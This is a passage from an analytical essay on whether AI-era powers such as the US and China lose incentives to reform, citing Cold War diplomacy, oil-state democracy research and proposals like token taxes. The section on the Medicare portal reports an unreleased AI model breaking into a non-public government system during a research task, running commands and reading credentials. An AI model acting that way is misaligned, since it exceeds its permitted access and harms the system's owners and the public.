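| India | Access to the full range of AI technology | Technology it already depends on |

Mari Pangestu, who advises Indonesia's government on the economy, said Indonesia should be able to belong to both and "choose the best system". In Newsfile's *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026), Madiyev listed investment, technology transfer, light regulation and access to markets. Developing countries also want money. AidData, a research group at an American university, has found Chinese grants or loans for projects that use AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries, including Ghana, whose newspapers once took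 up the case of Jimmy Wilson.

Governments have also pressed for better treatment and got some of it. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which were all restricted, objected to being kept a generation behind. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, and all three countries later joined Pax Silica. American chip companies had also lobbied hard against the rule, so these governments' objections don't fully explain its withdrawal. But the episode suggests that swing countries can change how a pole treats *them*.

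Nobody in these accounts cites domestic failings in the United States or China as a reason for joining or refusing a grouping. China detains dissidents and has interned Uyghurs in large numbers, and the United States has a very high rate of imprisonment. Governments may care about these failings, but they have not said so when explaining their choices on AI.

The nearest thing to an exception is foreign objections to Chinese chatbots. In early 2025 Italy blocked the Chinese company DeepSeek's app over data protection, Australia banned it from government devices, and South Korea stopped new downloads. Some users also object to the values built into exported models, including Chinese censorship. These complaints touch on China's political system, because Chinese law can compel companies to hand data to the state. But DeepSeek could satisfy South Korea without any change in China, because the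 objection was to how the app affected Koreans. The company revised its privacy policy for Korean users, and downloads resumed that April.

### Was the Cold War so different?

Cold War governments also bargained for material things. Egypt sought money from both sides for the Aswan dam, and India took American wheat and a Soviet steel plant. The embassy records contain no clear evidence that foreign criticism of segregation made any government change sides. We therefore can't conclude that today's audiences are weaker than Cold War ones just because no country has left Pax Silica over American prisons.

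A fairer test is whether officials fear that faults at home will lose them support. The *Brown* brief shows that Dean Acheson had that fear about segregation. No official in Washington or Beijing is known to have made a comparable argument about AI partners. The State Department has responded to WAICO's appeal by helping countries buy chips and warning them against joining. China has responded to Pax Silica with loans and training.

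This evidence has a serious limit, because Dudziak worked from diplomatic files that had been secret for decades. If an American ambassador cabled last month that police violence is hurting the United States in Jakarta, historians might not learn of it until the 2050s. Public statements are still informative, because Acheson and Eisenhower gave their warnings publicly.

Part of the difference may be that Cold War rivals competed over whose society was the better model, while IANS describes the new divide as one between technological sovereignty and dependence. A buyer choosing between suppliers has less reason to care what their societies are like. American officials and companies do also present the race as one between democracy and authoritarianism, but they mostly use that contrast to explain why others should buy American, and seldom to argue for changing anything in the United States.

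Public opinion might bring conditional support back. The Associated Press cites research by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which found people in middle-income countries becoming more positive about China on AI and trusting it more to regulate the technology, but the article doesn't explain why. If dislike of American conduct is part of the reason, American officials may eventually have to take notice. But Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia are not democracies, and their leaders can ignore public opinion more easily than India's could in the 1950s.

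Conditional support therefore seems to be the weak point today. Both powers still need other countries, and some of those countries can still turn to the rival. In the decision rule, V remains substantial, but g looks close to zero for reform and is high for chips and loans. On this evidence, AI has not yet caused the problem that step 3 describes.

### The Medicare portal

Australia, an ally with no intention of changing sides, got OpenAI to apologise in October 2026, which raises the question of what kind of pressure it used. In June, OpenAI had given an unreleased model a research task about public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* describes how the model ran into difficulty and then broke into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare,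 Australia's national health insurance system. It ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the model had reached patients' records.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the model entered the portal on 18 June and that OpenAI learned of it in August, while reviewing its training after its agents had hacked the American company Hugging Face. OpenAI told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month and raised it at the UN General Assembly.

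On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised in Sydney to a parliamentary committee on AI, after Sam Altman had declined to attend. Kwon admitted that the company's response was "not good enough" and agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He said OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with incomplete information, and had begun to monitor models in real time during training. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* adds that the company had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

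Australia had few features of a contested audience. It was a founding member of Pax Silica, it depends on the United States for its defence, and its government wanted more investment from American AI companies. There is no report that it threatened to turn to China, and it signed the San Francisco declaration less than six weeks after the hearing. Parliament's influence came from its power to question companies in public and to pass laws. The government was also considering whether the breach had broken existing law and whether to require companies to report AI security incidents.

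Rivalry between companies may have helped. Anthropic appeared at the same hearing and said it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar breach in Australia. An Australian ministry could switch from OpenAI to Anthropic quite easily, and OpenAI would care. But that would not count as exit in the audience argument, because both companies belong to the American pole.

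A year earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite case, using the rivalry with China as a reason for an ally to ask less of an American company. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke in Sydney in October 2025, when Australia was debating whether to let AI companies train on copyrighted work. According to Večernji list's *OpenAI odbio popustiti Australiji u sporu o autorskim pravima*, Lehane said the United States and China were in a "very real competition" over whether democratic or authoritarian values would shape AI. He presented countries as choosing between permissive American copyright rules and a stricter approach that holds AI back.

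The apology did not amount to reform, because OpenAI's new practice of reporting breaches quickly is a company policy that it could drop, as Google dropped its rule against weapons work. Kwon said OpenAI would support a legal duty to report. Such a law would bind the company in Australia whether or not the United States had a rival, and it would protect Australians from a fault in how American companies test their models. Americans would benefit only if OpenAI found it simpler to follow the same rule everywhere, or if Congress copied the law.

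## Whether states stop reforming when they need people less

In late 2026 both AI powers still need workers, soldiers and foreign suppliers. Under step 4 of the audience argument, the two powers would correct fewer of their own faults if AI ended most of that need. No modern state has stopped needing people altogether, so any test has to use states that came to need them less. Welfare states after 1989 and countries that ended conscription are poor tests, because their governments still depended on people's work. Rentier states, which depend largely on oil or mineral revenue, are better tests.

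### How oil might weaken the public

In early modern England and France, rulers who wanted more tax often had to give taxpayers a say in government. A government with oil revenue can tax its people lightly, and they may then demand less of it. Michael Ross (2001) calls this the taxation effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* and describes several other ways oil wealth may hold back democracy. Oil money can pay for jobs and favours that keep people content, or for a larger security force. A rich government can also stop independent groups from forming. And because oil production employs few people, it may not bring the education and skilled jobs that give workers bargaining power.

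Oil money can reduce a state's need for its people's taxes and work, but it can also pay for favours and police, which substitute for reform. If rentier states reform less, the reason could therefore be that they need people less or that they can afford to keep them quiet.

Even the taxation effect has critics. John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East whom Ross quotes, found little evidence that taxes there had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes had produced revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

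### The dispute over the evidence

Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and asked whether oil exports, as a share of the economy, helped predict the score five years later. His model allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score. He estimated that a country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products, whose production employs far more people, did not.

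Ross then added each explanation to the calculation to see how much of oil's effect it accounted for. The share of revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales accounted for 17 percent, and military spending for 6 percent. These tests are crude, but they suggest that the explanation most relevant to AI accounts for a fairly small part of the effect. Controlling for whether a country was in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa reduced the estimated effect of oil by more, about 40 percent, though the effect remained statistically significant.

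A more serious problem, which Ross mentions in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a significant effect when he compared each country only with its own past. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. They judged that resources had helped democracy or made no difference in 45 of the 53 states that relied on them most, and might have harmed it in the other eight.

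Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reused Haber and Menaldo's data and objected that most of the years were uninformative. No country produced $100 of oil per person, at 2007 prices, before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it.

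Andersen and Ross also point out that many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, but other countries democratized more over the same period. Haber and Menaldo missed this because their country histories had no comparison group. The political scientist Ranjit Lall later found support for Andersen and Ross after estimating values missing from the data.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016) studied 61 oil-producing countries from 1974 to 2008. They allowed oil's effect on democracy to differ between countries and found no robust long-run effect, even after 1980. They also report Anar Ahmadov's analysis of 29 earlier studies, which found a small negative effect overall, a somewhat stronger one in the Middle East and North Africa, and a positive one in Latin America.

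The narrower claim that oil helps existing dictatorships survive has wider support. Ross (2015) lists it among the robust findings of a literature that already included hundreds of studies. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that a general resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

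### When the oil runs down

If oil reduces the pressure on governments, the pressure should return when production falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries for up to twenty years after their oil production peaked. Before the peak, these countries' democracy scores had moved in line with those of other oil producers. Fifteen years after it, their scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than the general trend among oil producers would predict. The gain was about 13 points for countries whose production peaked after 1980.

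Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percent of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Governments did not become more violent in response, but the data do not show whether they were unwilling or unable to do so.

This seems to me the best evidence for the link between need and reform, because governments can rarely predict the exact year of peak production. But a government that loses its oil income has to rely on taxpayers again and also has less money for favours, and the study cannot separate these two effects. The oil states also remained much less democratic than countries without oil. With AI, even this delayed correction may not happen, since an AI system does not run out as an oil field does.

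### Oman, Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Governments with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned about $8,000 per person a year from oil and other resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money.

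Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear revolt. In the early 1970s Oman's sultan was fighting a Marxist rebellion in Dhofar province, and South Yemen, China and the Soviet Union were helping the rebels. The people of Dhofar were therefore a contested audience in a state that hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine accept that this fear can have this effect, but expect surveillance and armed drones to remove the danger of revolt for a government with advanced AI.

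Norway had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, with capable officials and little corruption, when companies found oil off its coast in 1969. The government taxed the oil heavily and put the proceeds into a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen by 2025. Norway remains one of the most democratic countries in the world.

Other evidence suggests that Norway's existing institutions protected it. According to Blanco and colleagues, Kevin Tsui found that large oil discoveries left undemocratic countries about 10 percentage points below the general trend towards democracy, but made no difference to countries that were already somewhat democratic. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* also found that the effect varies between countries, and Drago and Laine cite it for the conclusion that fairly democratic countries avoided harm. By Ross's estimates, income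 also matters. A new field producing $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if its income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 at $8,000.

This protection may not be permanent. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014 and concluded in *New Evidence on the Oil Democracy Nexus* that the curse reappears if the rule of law deteriorates.

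Norway also never stopped needing its workers. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay income tax, and money from the country's oil fund covers only about a quarter of the government's budget. Norway is therefore good evidence that a strong democracy can control a sudden fortune, but it cannot show whether a democracy would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens' work.

### What carries over to AI

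China is already authoritarian, and the best-supported finding about oil is that it helps authoritarian governments last. The United States is a rich democracy, and Ross noticed no harm from oil there or in Britain. On this evidence, AI wealth would be more likely to prolong one-party rule in China than to end elections in the United States.

In the United States, private companies collect AI profits, and the government gets only what it can tax. Andersen and Ross found that oil became harmful to democracy once governments collected the profits, so private ownership might make AI safer. But the companies that kept oil profits in Iran or Venezuela were mostly foreign, while American AI companies can lobby and fund candidates at home. If they paid much of the country's tax, the government might listen to them as carefully as it once listened to ordinary taxpayers.

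Private ownership of AI could also make elites more hostile to democracy. Thad Dunning argues that oil money made the rich in Latin America less afraid of elections, because governments could fund benefits without taxing private wealth. AI profits would be private wealth, so voters who wanted a share would have to tax the owners.

Democracy scores are also an imperfect measure of reform, because a government can correct particular faults without holding free elections. Saudi Arabia did this when it let women drive in June 2018. Oil still paid for most of its budget, but it wanted more women in paid work as part of a plan to depend less on oil, so its need for their labour probably played some part. Only weeks earlier, police had arrested several women who had campaigned for the change, which suggests that the government did not want to seem to be giving in to pressure.

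### Reasons to reform without an audience

Leaders have reason to correct faults that weaken their state, whoever is watching. The Soviet government suppressed genetics from 1948 in favour of the false theories of Trofim Lysenko, which promised better harvests. It abandoned him soon after Nikita Khrushchev fell from power in 1964, following poor results and years of complaints from scientists who saw how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. In 1978, Chinese officials who visited Japan and Western Europe saw how much richer those countries were, which helped Deng Xiaoping win support for opening the economy.

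This motive only pushes states to fix the faults they think are holding them back. China's leaders changed the economy but kept one-party rule, which they did not think was holding the country back. AI could also let states keep more of their faults without falling behind. Segregation wasted the talents of millions of Black Americans, which put the United States at a disadvantage in its scientific competition with the Soviet Union. That disadvantage would be much smaller if machines did the science.

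Courts, elections and a free press can correct faults that hurt people the state hardly needs. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, even though famine victims are usually poor and have little economic influence. In 2015 the US Supreme Court required every state to let same-sex couples marry. Gay Americans were a small minority, and the government did not need their support against a rival.

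These institutions depend on people to carry out their decisions. In 1957 the courts could not get nine children into school in Little Rock until Eisenhower sent soldiers. If a president controlled automated police and soldiers, there would be no officers who could refuse to help him defy a judge, so the courts would be weaker even if the law stayed the same.

Leaders and influential citizens may also support a reform because they think the existing practice is wrong. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, when Britain was one of the leading slave-trading countries, after hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the ban and the campaign to suppress other countries' trade cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income a year for sixty years. The enslaved people had no vote, and British planters' need for their labour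 was a reason to keep them enslaved. This is a serious difficulty for step 4, because a government made an expensive reform against its country's economic needs.

But the petitioners mattered to Parliament even if the enslaved people did not. In a state that needed few of its citizens, the people whose conscience counted might be a small group of leaders and company owners. Some such groups do choose well, though nobody can count on it. When Timor-Leste became independent in 2002, it was one of the world's most oil-dependent countries and lacked strong institutions. It still developed into a stable democracy, partly because its leaders believed in democracy and no single party dominated.

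The wish for international respect is another motive for reform, and it could survive even if a power did not need foreign help. But states can also win respect in easier ways. Saudi Arabia will host the men's football World Cup in 2034, and it was not required to become a democracy first.

Reforms can outlast the pressure that produced them, as the Norwegian eight-hour day and many veterans' benefits did. But they only cover faults that earlier lawmakers recognised. The Civil Rights Act bans restaurants from refusing Black customers, but it was not written for a state that can watch everyone's movements, or one whose welfare system depends on an AI company.

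### Propaganda and policing with AI

AI could also make the substitutes for reform cheaper. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year to cheer the public and change the subject. Government employees wrote most of them. At 100 tokens (pieces of text of about a word or less) per post, an AI model could write a year's worth with about 45 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, which is not unusual for a cheap model, that would cost about $45,000.

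Better arguments may matter more than a larger number of posts. In experiments published in 2025 with nearly 77,000 British adults, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with AI models shifted people's political opinions. Training the models to persuade made them more convincing but less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a government would first have to get its citizens to listen. It would also struggle to persuade them that their rent had fallen when it had not. Propaganda should work best on faults that most people do not experience, such as the treatment of prisoners or a small minority, which are also the faults for which sympathy from outsiders matters most.

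Policing may change more than propaganda, because it has always taken many people. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Software could now transcribe and search far more conversations than the Stasi could. The regime also needed people who would use force. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. The security forces had prepared to stop them but let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

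There is already some evidence that AI policing works. In *AI-tocracy*, the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests. Police still had to make the arrests, so the cameras helped officers do more but did not replace them.

In the invented example of the Berlin Wall, coercion lowered the leaders' payoff by 40, so under the decision rule it was the best choice only when the audience's support was worth more than about 73. If automation halved that loss to 20, coercion would be the best choice whenever the support was worth more than about 35. An AI power could therefore reform less while needing people just as much, so step 4's conclusion could come true even if step 3 is wrong.

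### No new reform, erosion and reversal

The claim that reform would "stop" can mean several things. In the mildest sense, a government keeps existing laws but makes no new ones. The evidence from oil supports this outcome best, because it mostly shows dictatorships lasting longer and fewer countries becoming democracies. It would matter a great deal to people whose problems no law yet covers, but very little to a pensioner whose rights are already secure.

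A reform can weaken slowly, without a dramatic decision, while most of the law remains in force. The federal minimum wage has stayed at $7.25 an hour since July 2009, and by 2025 it had lost about a third of its value to inflation. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the formula that decided which places needed federal approval to change their voting rules under the Voting Rights Act. On the same day, Texas said it would enforce a voter-identification law that federal judges had blocked. Neither reform weakened because the state needed people less.

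Democracy can also erode in a country with oil. Venezuela had elected its governments since 1958. After 1999 Hugo Chávez's government filled the Supreme Court with allies and took an opposition television channel off the air, while elections continued. High oil prices helped pay for the programmes that kept Chávez popular. But voters first elected him after years of low oil prices and corruption had discredited the older parties, so oil wealth is only part of the explanation.

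Active reversal, in which a government takes back rights that people already have, is rarer in democracies, but the United States has done it. After the Civil War the Republican Party needed Black votes in the South and passed laws in Congress to protect them. From the mid-1890s the party had secure national majorities without the South. When it regained control of the federal government in 1897, it did not restore the protections that Democrats had repealed in 1894. Southern states went on removing Black men from the electoral rolls. In Louisiana, the number of Black men registered to vote fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

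This fits step 4 better than any other example here. It also shows that being needed can harm people, since Southern landowners depended on Black workers throughout and used debt and vagrancy laws to keep them in place. Southern Democrats, not Republicans, took the vote away from Black Southerners, so the fact that Republicans no longer needed Black support explains why Washington allowed the reversal, but not why it began.

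Erosion seems the most likely of the three in the United States, where voters can defend popular programmes but may not notice when they weaken gradually. In China, where the public cannot remove the government, the lack of new reform is the clearer danger.

### Proposals to keep people powerful

Drago and Laine want AI to spread widely, in forms that people can own and use in their own work, so that income still comes from many people. The government would then still need its citizens, because it would depend on their earnings. Ross's finding that farm exports do not hold back democracy gives the idea some indirect support, since farming spreads income among many producers. Widespread AI could also make people harder to coerce by giving them better ways to organise and defend themselves.

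The proposal works only while a person with AI can do something useful that AI cannot do alone. A translator who owns an excellent translation program has little bargaining power if everyone else has it too. Spreading the most capable systems would also give them to terrorists, which is the danger von Knebel saw in cheap autonomous weapons.

Taxing the use of AI responds to the expected fall in revenue from work. *Position*, the 2026 paper on token taxes, uses a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work could raise:

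maximum labour tax as a share of GDP = s ÷ (1 + εs)

Here s is workers' share of national income and ε measures how far taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, a fall in s from 60 percent to 10 percent lowers the maximum from 46 percent of GDP to less than 10 percent.

A 10 percent token tax would add 10 cents to each dollar an AI company bills for tokens. Only final customers would pay it, because a tax on business use would discourage investment. The cloud companies that run the models would check the numbers against their own records. If that failed, officials would charge a standard rate for that type of model, an idea taken from Norway's oil tax. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model itself, the only one of these checks that would work reliably today. A company running its own copy of a published model could still avoid the tax.

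The tax would help leaders pay for reform without raising taxes on wages. It would do less to make the government need its people again, because a government living on the tax would still resemble a rentier state, though it would have some reason to keep households able to buy AI services. Propaganda would hardly become more expensive, since a 10 percent tax on $45,000 is $4,500. If leaders had already lost their reason to look after citizens, the tax would give them money for reform but no reason to spend it on them.

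Countries that buy AI from abroad would also gain, because they could collect the tax on their residents' use of the models. *Position* predicts that the United States will resist, as it did when it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital companies, and suggests that countries act together. Even then, the revenue would not give Kazakhstan or Indonesia more influence over how the AI powers treat their own people.

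Public ownership of shares in AI companies would give citizens an income that does not depend on their work. It would not change how much states need their citizens, but it could make reversal riskier for politicians because a large group of voters would have something definite to lose. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Popularity protected the dividend for years, but in 2016 the governor halved it, and the state's highest court ruled that he could.

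A fund also depends on the politics around it. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll attribute the strength of democracy in Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, to reform of the institutions that govern political competition. They suggest that sovereign wealth funds may result from politicians' willingness to spend money well rather than cause it. If they are right, copying Norway's fund without its elections and courts would achieve little. Who owns the shares also matters, since government shares would give leaders another source of income, while shares held by each citizen would be harder to take away.

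None of these proposals deals directly with automated policing. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group, proposed that developers train AI systems to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. This would make coercion harder by restoring something like the soldier's ability to disobey. But whoever controls a system's training could remove the refusal, so the government would have to let outsiders inspect the systems regularly.
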